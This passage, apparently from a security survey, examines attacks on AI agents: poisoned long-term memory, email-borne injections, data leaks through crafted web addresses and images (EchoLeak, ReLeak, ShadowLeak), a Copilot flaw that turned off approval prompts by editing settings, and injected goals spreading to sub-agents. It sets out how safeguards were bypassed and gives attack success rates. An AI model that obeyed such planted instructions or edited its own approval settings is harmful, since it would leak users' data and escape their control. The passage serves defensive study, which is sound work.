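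Yang and colleagues distinguish two ways the false content can survive many sessions later. In persistence, the system retrieves an entry it wrote or changed during the original attack, while in propagation it retrieves a different entry that picked up the false content afterwards. For example, the invoice agent might follow the copying rule in May and then store a record of having sent the copies. In June, the system could retrieve this record as evidence of how the user likes invoices handled.

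Both happened in all five systems. With the revised payloads, 37% to 63% of the sessions that retrieved false content retrieved at least one entry of the second kind, usually together with an original one. A user who deleted the original entry would often have left another behind. Yang and colleagues suggest that having the same instruction in several entries may also make it look like an established practice.

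In the sequences that mixed all four domains, the attack again worked mainly on tasks in the attacker's chosen domain. A-MEM retrieved the false content for 82% of those tasks and 66% of the others. When the content was retrieved, the agent acted on it in 27% of tasks in the chosen domain but only 5% of the others. The other tasks were protected mostly because the model ignored retrieved entries that didn't fit them.

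### A fuller memory

Most of these experiments start with an empty memory, but an assistant that someone has used for months would already have memories stored. Yang and colleagues therefore ran the mixed sequences again after loading each memory system with an average of 48 ordinary conversations, or about 500 messages. This table compares the two sets of results.

| Memory system | Later tasks affected, empty memory | Later tasks affected, after about 50 sessions | Runs affected at least once, empty memory | Runs affected at least once, after about 50 sessions |
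|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 8.2% | 4.7% | 47% | 31% |
| Graphiti | 2.7% | 1.5% | 25% | 13% |
| Letta | 14.3% | 0% | 38% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 6.4% | 2.6% | 32% | 22% |
| Memora | 8.4% | 5.3% | 60% | 45% |

Every rate fell. The cause is fairly clear for A-MEM and Memora, which retrieved the payload much less often because it now had to compete with hundreds of ordinary messages for a limited number of retrieval slots. Memora's retrieval rate, for instance, dropped from 74% to 44% of later tasks. Both systems still stored the payload in nearly every run, and the agent was about as likely as before to act on it after retrieval.

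The last two columns matter more to an individual user, because one unwanted bank transfer may be enough for an attacker. With Memora and a full memory, the attack affected only 5% of later tasks, but it affected at least one task in 45% of runs. Runs averaged about 21 later tasks, so the attack had many chances to succeed even at a low rate per task.

Letta's results changed the most. In the earlier mixed sequences, the attack still affected about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later, probably because the false content had entered the core memory that Letta always supplies. With a full memory, the content seems to have rarely reached the core, and the attack never succeeded. Yang and colleagues suggest that existing memories influence what Letta moves into the core. If so, whether an attack fails completely or lasts a long time could depend on what is in memory when the payload arrives.

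### Attacks by email

An inbox is a natural target for this kind of attack because anyone who knows the address can write to it. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, simulated an office assistant that handled email and calendar invitations. They adapted five memory designs from earlier research, ran each with four models, and gave every assistant the memories of a made-up working week. They then ran 16 attack scenarios five times each. In one scenario, an email falsely claimed that a colleague had a new email address, which could lead the assistant to send later messages to the attacker.

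The assistants stored the false content in about 98% of cases, and it changed their later behaviour in about 60%. The first figure is so high because most of these designs store every incoming message in some form, instead of having a model select which ones to save. The two exceptions, Mem0 and ExpeL, transform the content before storing it and sometimes lose the false part.

ExpeL acted on this attack least often, at rates between 28% and 63% across the four models. It stores records of past tasks as examples to learn from, and Torres and colleagues think the models therefore treated the false content as less authoritative than a stored fact. However, an ordinary prompt injection worked against ExpeL 92% of the time and almost never against most of the other designs.

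*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack called MemGhost using a real mail server. The attack is a single email, and the attacker can't question the agent beforehand or try again after seeing its response. Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent stored the false memory, gave the user no sign of it, and later behaved as the attacker wanted. Requiring that the user see no sign makes this test stricter than the other tests, since a user who notices a strange update can delete it.

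The 56 test cases ran under two conditions. In the foreground condition, the user asked the agent to go through the inbox. In the background condition, the agent checked it on a schedule, with no user waiting for a reply. OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 failed in 75% of foreground cases and 87.5% of background cases. An agent built with Anthropic's developer toolkit, the Claude Code SDK, and running on Sonnet 4.6 failed in 48% of foreground cases and 71% of background cases. The attack succeeded most often against OpenClaw with Grok 4.1 Fast, in 91% of background cases. Users have fewer opportunities to notice an attack during background work because the agent may not send them a message.

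MiniMax-M2.5 resisted the attack better than other models because it often printed its reasoning in its reply, where the user could see what it was doing. In the foreground condition, it stored the false memory 98% of the time, but the complete attack succeeded in only 21% of cases. Zhang and colleagues warn that these attacks may be harder to spot in newer models, which tend to work without such commentary.

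The researchers' choice of cases raises the success rates. They wrote 200 candidate cases and placed each false memory directly into OpenClaw running GPT-5.4. They kept only the 108 that made the agent misbehave and took the 56 test cases from these. If the 92 discarded cases had all counted as failed attacks, a success rate of 87.5% would correspond to roughly 47% of the original set. That is still high for one email from a stranger, and it is a better figure to compare with results from benchmarks that didn't select their cases this way.

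### Why OpenClaw scored both 6% and 88%

OpenClaw has one of the lowest attack success rates in this research, about 6% in MPBench, and also one of the highest, 87.5% in the background test by Zhang and colleagues. The selection of cases explains part of the gap, but the payload probably explains more. Zhang and colleagues also tried five simple handwritten attacks on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, using the same 56 cases, and none succeeded. The attack that reached 87.5% used the same agent, model and false memories but a different email.

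Pulipaka and colleagues found a similar effect when they compared their attack with an earlier one. The earlier attack got false preferences and personal details into GPT-5.4's memory in 3% of cases, and theirs did so in 99%. On DeepSeek V4-Pro, the rates were 79% and 96%. The large gap between the models nearly disappeared under the stronger attack, so a low success rate may reflect a weak attack more than a resistant model.

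The payload also has to suit the stage the attacker is targeting. Torres and colleagues tested whether a payload from AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection within a single session, would still work when stored in memory. The assistants stored it about as often as the other false content, but it changed what they did later in at most 17% of cases. Its wording did not resemble the user's later requests, so the assistants seldom retrieved it.

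A model's results also depend on the kind of false memory. Sonnet 4.6's rate is 3% when calculated from Pulipaka and colleagues' rates and 71% in Zhang and colleagues' background test. The 3% applies to memories that direct an agent's actions, whereas Zhang and colleagues mostly planted facts and preferences that could mislead the agent in areas such as health or money. The 71% is more comparable to the 64% of false preferences and personal details that Sonnet 4.6 saved with its own tool in the other experiment.

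More capable models do not always act on poisoned memories less often. Of the four models that Torres and colleagues tested, the small Llama 3.1 8B was the least likely overall to act on a false memory. With one memory design, this was partly because it struggled to do what the user asked, requesting more information or calling the wrong tools. A stronger model is more likely to recognise an attack, but it is also better at carrying out the attack if it accepts the false memory.

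The software around the model can also change the result. GPT-5.5 saved nearly every false preference when Pulipaka and colleagues presented documents and memory tools the way OpenAI's products do, but fewer when they copied Anthropic's or Google's setup. OpenClaw's memory may also have worked differently in the two experiments that used it. Dash and colleagues say it retrieves memories by searching, while Zhang and colleagues say some stored files are part of the context for each task. A false entry in one of those files would reach the model without a search.

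So far, attacks have also worked when delivered live, and the highest rates come from the experiment with a real mail server. There is less evidence about hosted consumer assistants. Pulipaka and colleagues tried 25 attacks on each of three live products and got the false memory stored in 24 cases on ChatGPT, 24 on Claude and 22 on Kimi. Because they chose attacks that had already worked in their simulations, the results show that such attacks usually reach memory in the real product too, but not how often these products would save planted memories in general. They checked only whether the assistant saved the memory, so we don't know how often these products later retrieve and act on such memories.

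## How can an injected instruction turn an agent's tools against its user?

An agent acts on a planted instruction or a false memory through its tools. Some risks are obvious from a tool's purpose, since an agent that can pay bills can pay the wrong person. Less obviously, an agent can leak data with a tool that seems only to read, and a tool for editing documents can give the agent powers its user never granted.

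### What a web address can carry

To open a page, a browser sends the page's address to the server that hosts it. The start of the address names the site, and almost any text can follow. Search engines, for instance, put the user's search terms there. Servers commonly keep a log of the addresses they receive. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that if an agent requests an address that points to an attacker's site and contains private data, the attacker can read the data in the log. This works even if no page exists at that address, because the request itself contains the data.

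A developer might remove the invoice agent's ability to send email but let it visit suppliers' websites to check their details. The agent would still meet all three of Willison's conditions for data theft, because visiting a site also communicates with it. A planted instruction could make the agent visit a web address that contains the amounts on this month's invoices. The travel assistant that Unit 42 attacked leaked its user's bookings this way, through a tool for reading web pages.

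The problem is about as old as chatbots with web access. Rehberger reported it to OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, and Microsoft stopped Bing Chat from loading outside images that May, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. Researchers have since found dozens of similar flaws in other AI products. In *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection*, Schwartzman (2024) got ChatGPT to leak personal data by opening a web address. At the time, ChatGPT could open any address a user asked for, while Claude, Bing and Gemini could not. Schwartzman warned that ChatGPT's new memory feature made the attack worse, because an attacker could plant text instructing ChatGPT to keep watching for a particular kind of personal data.

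### Images, links and fetched pages

For the leak to happen, something has to request the address. It can be the user's browser, the user, or the agent.

A chatbot's reply can include images from other websites. To display one, the browser or app automatically requests the image from its web address. If the model has written private data into that address, the request sends the data to the website as soon as the reply appears. Because the model has not called a tool, a safeguard that inspects tool calls would find nothing to block.

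The model can also put the address behind a link. Normally the data is sent only when the user clicks, so a careful user may first notice that the link looks odd. But PromptArmor, a security company, pointed out in February 2026 that apps such as Telegram and Slack generate link previews, and that a preview makes the same kind of request as a click. When an agent replies through such an app, the data can be sent before the user has read the message. OpenClaw was vulnerable to this by default when used through Telegram.

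An agent with a browsing tool can request the address itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it had access to a user's Gmail account and the web. The agent read an email with visually hidden instructions, searched the inbox for sensitive data, then used its browsing tool to visit an address that contained what it had found. Its discoverers reported that the attack succeeded every time in repeated controlled tests. Because the request came from the service's computers, it might leave no trace in the user's browser or in the monitoring software on an employer's machines.

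Even a request that never reaches a website can leak data. Before contacting a site, a computer looks up its name in the domain name system, the internet's directory, and that lookup can reach a server controlled by the name's owner. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reported on a set of weaknesses called SalesBleed that exposed customer records from Salesforce's agents through such lookups. If a developer blocks web requests but not lookups, data can still leak.

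### EchoLeak, 2025

EchoLeak, listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws, used an image to get data past several layers of protection. Researchers at Aim Security found it in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Word and Teams. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account.

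Copilot answers a question by searching the employee's mailbox, files and Teams chats and placing what it finds in the context window. The attack started with an email from outside the company, which the employee didn't have to open. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, the search could return the attacker's email together with internal documents. The instructions in the email led Copilot to pick out the most sensitive information in its context window and write it into the address of an image. The browser then requested the image, which sent the information out as part of the address.

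Reddy and Gujral (2025) note in their case study, *EchoLeak*, that Copilot could not send emails on its own. Microsoft had also anticipated parts of the attack, and the researchers had to get past four safeguards.

| Safeguard | Purpose | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier that looks for prompt injection in incoming text | Keep the email away from the model | The email read like a request to the employee and never mentioned an AI |
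| A filter that removes outside links and images from replies | Stop Copilot from displaying an attacker's address | The filter missed a less common way of writing the address |
| A list of sites from which the browser may load images | Block requests to unknown servers | A Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch other addresses on request |
| References to the sources of an answer | Show the user which documents Copilot drew on | The email gave Copilot a reason not to mention it |

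Once it got past the first two safeguards, the attack could work if the employee clicked a link. Using the image and the Teams service removed the need for a click. Ravia calls the result a zero-click attack, but the employee still had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. The researchers made this likely by writing an email relevant to many everyday work questions.

Anything in Copilot's context window could leak, including the conversation so far and the documents it had retrieved. What an attacker got would depend partly on what the employee asked, because the attacker could not simply download the whole mailbox.

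Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make a model use trusted data without the user's consent. He compares the email to a program with few privileges that gets a more privileged program to open files for it. Copilot is in the same position as the compiler in Hardy's confused deputy example.

Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and published an advisory on 11 June. Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. The company rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Both records list the attack as requiring no account and no action by the victim.

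Ravia describes EchoLeak as the first zero-click flaw in a major AI application that did concrete damage without relying on particular user behaviour. His definition excludes earlier attacks in which the user pointed a chatbot to a malicious page, or which could leak only certain data. Willison saw EchoLeak as an extended version of a leak already found in a dozen products. The method of getting data out was familiar by then, but the way the injected text got in was more worrying, because anyone could email an employee and wait for Copilot to find the message.

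### ReLeak, 2026

On 3 December 2026, the same research group, now Cato AI Labs, disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which it named ReLeak. Cato's researchers built the attacks to look for weaknesses, although the headline of *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) refers to a campaign to steal data from victims.

The three ReLeak attacks begin like EchoLeak, with an unread email that Copilot retrieves while answering an ordinary request. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), one sends data out through the address of an image, another through a link to a saved file, and the third through code that Copilot runs. The code ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to block outgoing traffic but failed to. Microsoft fixed the flaws on 17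 September, 11 November and 15 November, and Cato knew of no real attacks that used them.

The image route also used a relay, as EchoLeak had with Teams. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) explains that the browser sent the data to the attacker through Bing. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a June 2026 attack that also used Bing as the relay. The victim clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address, and the link carried the attacker's instructions into Copilot's search. Copilot could then leak emails, login codes, meeting details and company files. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* identifies the Bing flaw as a server-side request forgery, in which a server makes a request on someone else's behalf that it should have refused.

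In each case, a Microsoft service was reasonably included on the browser's list of trusted sites, and the service passed the data on. The service was therefore a second confused deputy, because it used its trusted status on behalf of an attacker who was not on the list. Microsoft can fix each relay as researchers report it, but a large company runs many services that fetch web addresses for legitimate purposes.

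Faisal (2026) reports in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* that Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Still, the conclusion is hard to dismiss, because an email from a stranger could start the same kind of leak in the same product about eighteen months after Microsoft's first fix. CoSnitch, another attack that Microsoft patched in 2026, combined malicious links with memory poisoning, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*.

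### Checking the exact address

The relays are one reason a list of trusted sites gives incomplete protection. OpenAI gives two more. Many legitimate sites forward visitors to other addresses, so a request can start at a trusted site and end at an attacker's. A strict list also produces many false alarms, which can teach people to click through warnings without reading them.

OpenAI checks the whole address instead of the site. It runs a web crawler, a program that collects public addresses without access to anyone's conversations or accounts. If the crawler has already recorded the exact address, the agent may load it automatically, because an address that existed before the conversation is unlikely to contain private data from it. If the crawler hasn't recorded the address, the system tells the agent to try another source or warns the user that the address may include information from the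 conversation.

This check would let the invoice agent open a supplier's public contact page but stop it from automatically opening a new address built from invoice amounts, even on the same supplier's site. OpenAI applies the check to searches and page visits in Deep Research, the target of the ShadowLeak attack, and can show users the data that would go to a third party before they decide whether to send it.

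Some information can still leak. If an agent can choose among several public pages that an attacker controls, the attacker can learn something from which one it opens. One choice among N pages conveys at most log₂ N bits, or about 10 bits for a thousand pages. A newly written address can carry a whole paragraph, so the check makes large leaks much slower, but a short code or a yes-or-no answer could still leak. OpenAI acknowledges this limit in its technical paper. Rehberger suggests stopping the agent from visiting the same address twice in a session, which would reduce the leak further.

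Rehberger also doubts that every team at OpenAI will remember to apply the check. The Mac app previously shipped without a safeguard that the website already had. The check also blocks only one way for data to leave. An agent that has accepted a planted instruction can still send an email if it has permission to, unless network restrictions or some other control prevents it.

### Data the agent has already seen

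Apart from ShadowLeak's perfect score in controlled tests, these cases show little about how readily a model leaks private data. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) measured this with a fictional bank's agent, using the banking tasks in AgentDojo. The researchers planted instructions to send out data that the agent had come across while doing the user's task. Earlier leak tests in AgentDojo concerned data that was already in the attacker-controlled content, such as a security code in an email.

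The agent read the planted text in the result of a tool call, and the data leaked through its email tool rather than through a web address. The model still had a similar decision to make about whether to pass on information from its context.

Across 16 tasks and six models, the attack succeeded about 20% of the time on average. It succeeded most often against Llama 4, at 40%. The rate depended heavily on what the attacker asked for. When the attacker used the planted text to ask for personal data other than a password, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied in 93% of cases and Llama 4 in 55%. When the attacker asked only for the password, every model except Llama 4 refused every time.

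When a request asked for the password and one other item, most models that fell for the attack sent the other item but withheld the password. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 4 disclosed the password, in three (18.75%) and two (12.5%) of the 16 tasks, respectively. When a request asked for the password and two other items, most of the models disclosed the password at least once.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the models' caution about passwords to safety training. The models seem to have learned that sharing a password is dangerous, but a home address or an account balance can also harm someone if it reaches a stranger. A model has to consider who will receive the information as well as what kind of information it is, since it may be appropriate to send the same address to the user's bank.

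The researchers then wrote 32 more tasks and tested GPT-4o on all 48. The average attack success rate was about 15%. It was higher in tasks like looking up account information or changing login details, and lower in tasks like transferring money. An instruction to collect and send personal data presumably stands out less when the user's request also involves collecting it.

The defences also performed differently on the larger set. On the original 16 tasks, a detector that scanned tool results and a method that repeated the user's request after each tool call both reduced the attack success rate to zero. On all 48 tasks, no defence stopped every attack, and repeating the request was much less effective. The detector and a filter that limited the agent to the tools it needed still kept the rate close to zero, but the detector also prevented the agent from completing a lot of legitimate work.

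These rates shouldn't be applied to agents in late 2026. All six models date from 2025 or earlier. There were 16 tasks for each kind of request, so a different result on one task changes a model's rate by over six percentage points. The pattern may last longer than the percentages, since planted leaks also succeeded less often than planted sabotage in Pulipaka and colleagues' 2026 tests.

### Damaged files and changed settings

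If an agent has permission to edit files, an injected instruction can make it delete a year of invoices or replace a supplier's bank details in a spreadsheet. The user may lose data or pay the wrong account, but the agent gains no new abilities. If someone notices in time, a backup can restore the files.

Other files determine what the agent itself can do. A settings file specifies which actions need the user's approval, which tools the harness loads and which programs the agent may run. An instruction file contains guidance, such as a project's naming conventions, that the harness adds to the context window at the start of each session. Coding agents often keep both in the project folder, among the files they normally edit. If a planted instruction gets the agent to change one of them, the attacker can gain more options in every later step.

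The two kinds of harm are connected because once an attacker has widened an agent's powers, the agent can do more damage to the user's ordinary files, including files unrelated to the original task.

### The GitHub Copilot settings flaw

This happened with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that runs in Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, and is separate from Microsoft 365 Copilot. In Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, Rehberger describes how he used the assistant's agent mode to take control of a developer's computer through a flaw listed as CVE-2025-53773.

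In Rehberger's demonstration, Copilot read a source code file that contained planted instructions. The instructions could also have come from a web page, a bug report or the result of a tool call. Copilot normally needed the developer's approval to run a command on the computer, but it could create and edit files in the project without asking. It saved the edits straight to disk, so the developer couldn't review them first.

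One of those files held the project's settings, including an experimental option that turned off every request for approval. The planted text got Copilot to switch this option on with its file-editing tool. Copilot could then run commands and browse the web without the developer's approval. The attack worked on Windows, macOS and Linux.

Rehberger first had Copilot open the computer's calculator, a harmless way to prove that an attacker could run a program of their choice. He then showed that the agent could download malware and connect the machine to a server that controlled it remotely. He also described, but did not demonstrate, how an attacker with that much access could encrypt the developer's files for ransom or hide instructions in other projects, which might spread as colleagues downloaded them.

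The developer's approval failed as a safeguard because a tool that needed no approval could edit the file that controlled the approvals. The risk of a file-editing tool therefore depends on what each file it can edit controls.

Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft, which was already tracking the issue, fixed it in its August update. Two other researchers, Markus Vervier and Ari Marzuk, seem to have found it independently. The US cybersecurity agency CISA rated the flaw's technical impact as total but listed no known exploitation in the public record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025). The attack required the developer to do something, such as ask Copilot to work with the planted file.

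Rehberger found other files in the project folder that could lead to the same result, including one that lists tasks for the editor to run. He recommended that agents show their changes to a person before saving them. Fixing the settings file did not prevent the injection itself. According to The Stack, GitHub's Michael Stepankin tested several models in Copilot's chat extension and found Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, the hardest to trick, but he could still trick it reliably.

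### One coding agent changes another

After reports like this one, developers of coding agents began to stop the agents from editing their own settings without permission. But many programmers run more than one agent on the same project, perhaps to have one check the other's work. In September 2025, Rehberger showed in Embrace The Red's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* that one agent could still edit another agent's settings.

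Rehberger's example used GitHub Copilot and Anthropic's Claude Code. Copilot reads content with a planted instruction and uses its file-editing tool to add the attacker's tool server to Claude Code's configuration. It can also rewrite Claude Code's instructions. When the developer next opens Claude Code, it loads the new configuration and runs the attacker's code. Claude Code could then change Copilot's files. Rehberger describes this as agents "freeing" each other. The agents only need access to the same folder, not any information about each other.

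Rehberger demonstrated Copilot making the changes and Claude Code running the code. Microsoft did not consider the report severe enough for an immediate fix, but left open later improvements. The attack works only if a developer uses two agents on one project and the first agent obeys the planted instruction. Rehberger argued that the problem goes beyond these two products, since it comes from agents being able to write to each other's configuration.

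Willison (2025) agreed that the newer protections lose much of their value when several agents work side by side. A protection that covers only an agent's own settings works only if every other agent in the folder is equally careful with those settings. Kaplan (2026), in *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents*, tested the same technique six months later and found it still worked, even though agents had become better at protecting themselves.

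Rehberger mainly advises keeping each agent's configuration where other agents can't reach it. If that isn't practical, an agent should at least ask the user before writing to the hidden files and folders that usually hold settings. This would interrupt the user less than asking for approval of every edit, but the developer would need to know where all the relevant files are, including those of other developers' agents.

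### Instruction files as a form of memory

An instruction file works much like the memory stores that Dash and colleagues describe. Any tool that can edit the file serves as a write function, and the harness retrieves the file's contents when a new session begins. If an injected instruction adds a false rule, the rule remains after the web page or email that started the attack is gone.

Retrieval is also more reliable than in many memory systems. A coding agent that loads its instruction file automatically, as Hermes loads its memory, will have the false rule in its context window every time, even after thousands of ordinary conversations.

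An injected rule works only if the model acts on it, and the model may refuse if the rule is plainly harmful. But a sensible-looking rule is hard to spot in a file that normally contains the developer's own guidance. If the invoice agent had such a file, the supplier's line about sending copies could appear between a rule for naming folders and a rule for rounding amounts.

A model has even less chance to block an attack made through a changed settings file, because the harness applies the setting directly. In the Copilot case, the harness stopped asking for approval, so a more careful model could have helped only by refusing to edit the file.

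A poisoned instruction file can also spread further than a poisoned ChatGPT memory, which affects one account. Teams usually share a project through a system that copies files between their computers. If a developer accepts a changed instruction file along with the rest of an agent's work, the agents of everyone else on the project may load it too.

Safeguards for long-term memory can easily miss a malicious edit to an agent's instruction file. A filter that checks calls to a memory tool won't examine an ordinary file edit, and clearing the agent's saved memories may leave the instruction file untouched. A developer could make the file read-only, but people often want an agent to update it, for example to record a correction so they don't have to repeat it. Showing the user each proposed change would still allow such updates, but it only helps if the user reads them. Shared files are easier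 to inspect and repair than a hidden memory index, because they are plain text and many teams keep a history of every edit. With that history, someone who suspects an attack can see when the false line appeared and restore the earlier version.

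## How does an injected goal pass from an agent to the sub-agents it creates?

An agent creates a sub-agent with a tool call. It writes a task for the new agent, and the harness starts a second loop with its own context window. An injected goal can enter that window either in the task the parent agent writes or in text the harness copies from the parent's context.

### What a new sub-agent receives

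Every sub-agent gets a brief, a description of its task written by the parent. *Subagent Delegation*, Nous Research's guide to delegation in Hermes, stresses that a sub-agent knows nothing of the earlier conversation. If the parent asks it to fix "the error", it won't know which error, so the parent has to put all the relevant background into the brief. The delegation rules in *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use sub-agents, also require every brief to be self-contained.

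When a task needs more background than a brief can easily hold, a harness can fork the parent, which means starting the sub-agent with a copy of the parent's whole conversation. Anthropic's Claude Code can start forks on its own by default. A fork takes less computation than a fresh sub-agent that needs the same background, because it can reuse computation already done on the parent's conversation. OpenAI's Codex can fork too. The code in *Capture the lifecycle* (2026) gives the child a snapshot of the parent's history, and the child then runs independently.

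Sub-agents also receive tools and usually the project's instruction files. The documentation for three products describes these defaults:

| Product | Conversation | Instruction files | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A brief, or a full copy in a fork | Yes, for most sub-agents | Most of the parent's tools, or all of them in a fork |
| Hermes | A brief | Yes | The parent's tools, except a few such as messaging and saving to shared memory |
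| OpenClaw | A brief, or a full copy on request and in Discord threads | Two files | Nearly all tools, except those for managing sessions |

OpenClaw also lets a sub-agent fall back on the main agent's stored credentials. OpenClaw can't yet fully isolate each agent's credentials, according to *Sub-agents*, its guide for version 2026.5.7. In Codex, a sub-agent inherits the sandbox policy of the session that created it, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*.

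A false rule in an instruction file can reach a sub-agent even if neither the brief nor the copied conversation contains it. If an earlier attack added the rule about copying invoices to such a file, the harness may load that rule into each sub-agent. Saved memories spread less easily. For example, an ordinary Claude Code sub-agent doesn't load the main conversation's automatic memory, so a false entry there reaches the sub-agent only if the parent repeats it.

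### An injected goal in the brief

If the invoice agent has accepted the false preference, the agent may repeat it in the brief for each supplier's sub-agent. In Claude Code, a sub-agent has good reason to comply because it treats messages from the agent that launched it as normal task direction, although these messages don't count as the user's approval for an action that needs permission. If the brief seems odd, the sub-agent may be unable to check it with the user. Hermes removes the tool for asking the user questions from all sub-agents, and Claude Code removes it from all except forks.

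In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that used this route. They built a company assistant with an orchestrator and two specialist agents, one that looked up employee records in a database and one that sent emails. The database had a public table and a private table containing social security numbers. The assistant could open the private table only for users with the right privileges.

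The attacker, who lacked those privileges, planted an instruction in the public table. When a privileged user later asked an ordinary question, the database agent could find the instruction and fetch the private numbers. Its report then led the orchestrator to tell the email agent to send them to the attacker. The email agent never saw the planted instruction, only a routine request from the orchestrator to send an email.

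Naik and colleagues ran the attack 3,000 times on each of five models from 2025. With GPT-4.1 mini in every role, it succeeded about once in every 4 to 9 user requests, depending on the size of the database and whether the attacker knew its structure. It succeeded about once in every 9 to 20 requests with Gemini 2.5 Flash and once in every 17 to 56 with GPT-4.1. The attack almost never worked on o4-mini and, in the main test, never worked on Claude Sonnet 4.

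These figures cover the whole chain, so they don't measure how often the email agent would have obeyed a harmful brief once it received one. The specialists also existed before the user's request, whereas a coding agent often creates sub-agents as it works. That difference probably matters little here, since both kinds of sub-agent depend on the orchestrator's instructions.

### An injected goal in copied context

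A forked sub-agent can adopt an injected goal that its parent ignored. Suppose the invoice agent opens the bad invoice, ignores the false line and forks a sub-agent to check some bank details. The harness copies the line with the rest of the conversation. The sub-agent, working on a different task, could then mistake the line for the user's wish.

A parent that recognises an attack can protect sub-agents that start fresh by keeping the attack out of their briefs. It can't protect a fork this way, because the harness copies the parent's context into the fork. But the fork receives the payload in its original place, inside a tool result, so it may have clues about the source that a brief would have left out, including the parent's own remarks if the parent had noticed something wrong.

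### The model of Cai, Zhang and Hei

Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, formally model how a compromise spreads after an attacker has taken over one agent. The agents form a tree with a main agent, a₀, at the root. Every other agent has exactly one parent, and each agent has a role, such as planning or verification.

For an agent a, m(a) is its accessible memory or context. This is broader than long-term memory because it includes the current conversation. When agent a creates agent b, the model allows three kinds of inheritance:

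- **Full:** b can receive everything in m(a).
- **Partial:** b can receive only a part of m(a) that the parent selects.
- **None:** b receives nothing from m(a).

Cai and colleagues give three rules that a safe system should follow. A sub-agent's memory must stay within the limits of its kind of inheritance. A sub-agent may use only the tools and other resources authorised for its role. An agent may stop another agent only if it has permission to stop agents and is either the other agent's direct parent or the main agent. A developer can make explicit exceptions to this last rule.

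A system could follow all three rules and still spread an injection, because the rules limit how much a sub-agent receives but don't check whether it is true. For instance, the parent could pass on the false preference about invoices as useful background, and partial inheritance would allow it. The rules reduce a sub-agent's exposure, but a person or program still has to recognise that the preference is false.

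The researchers compared three open-source frameworks with the model: OpenClaw, Hermes and Agent Zero. They found four weaknesses:

| Weakness | OpenClaw | Hermes and Agent Zero |
|---|---|---|
| A sub-agent inherits context that its task doesn't need | Yes | Limited to what the parent includes at the start |
| A sub-agent has tools that its role doesn't need | Yes | Yes, but harder to exploit |
| A running sub-agent doesn't receive later changes to the parent's context | Yes | Yes |
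| One sub-agent can stop another with the same parent | Yes | Not applicable |

### Full copying and nine descendants

The paper's most general result follows from the first weakness. If every new agent receives a full copy of its parent's context, a payload ε in the main agent's context will pass to all the sub-agents it creates from then on, and to all their descendants. Sub-agents created before ε entered the context are unaffected.

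Suppose the invoice agent creates three sub-agents, one for each region where the user has suppliers. Each of these creates two more, one to read the invoices and one to file them. The invoice agent then has 3 + (3 × 2) = 9 descendants. If it has already opened the bad invoice and every new agent receives a full copy, all nine will have the false line.

Now suppose the first regional sub-agent gets a clean, narrow brief instead of a copy, and passes on only what its own two sub-agents need from that brief. The false line doesn't reach any of those three agents, so the number of contaminated descendants falls from nine to six. A narrow brief protects more agents when it is given near the top of the tree. If a single agent at the bottom had received the clean brief instead, only that agent would have been spared.

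The three stay clean only if they don't come across the payload another way. For example, the sub-agent that reads invoices for the first region must not open the bad invoice itself. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a run in which an orchestrator used one sub-agent to do a task and another to verify it. Both fetched the same web page, which contained a planted instruction to delete a file, and both obeyed it. The instruction didn't need to be in their briefs because each sub-agent read the page itself.

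Cai and colleagues describe the full-copying result as a worst case, and current products make the nine-agent version fairly unlikely. By default, OpenClaw and Hermes don't let sub-agents create other sub-agents. Claude Code allows three layers below the main conversation, but a fork can't create another fork. If the three regional agents in the example were forks, they would all inherit the line, but whether the six below them received it would depend on their briefs. A single layer can still be wide, since Claude Code normally allows up to 20 sub-agents at once.

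### The inheritance test in OpenClaw

To test whether sub-agents inherit rules, Cai and colleagues gave OpenClaw's main agent a rule to read a particular file and report its contents whenever a message contained a certain keyword. They then had it create a sub-agent to tell jokes about history. Nobody told this sub-agent about the file or the rule, but when it received a message containing the keyword, it read the file and reported the contents.

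The test shows that a sub-agent can inherit an instruction unrelated to its job, but not how often it would obey one planted by an attacker, because the researchers supplied the rule. Cai and colleagues also describe the inheritance as live, because the sub-agent reported text that they had added to the file after creating it. That result doesn't require a continuing link to the parent's context, since a sub-agent with a copy of the rule would also open the file and find the new text.

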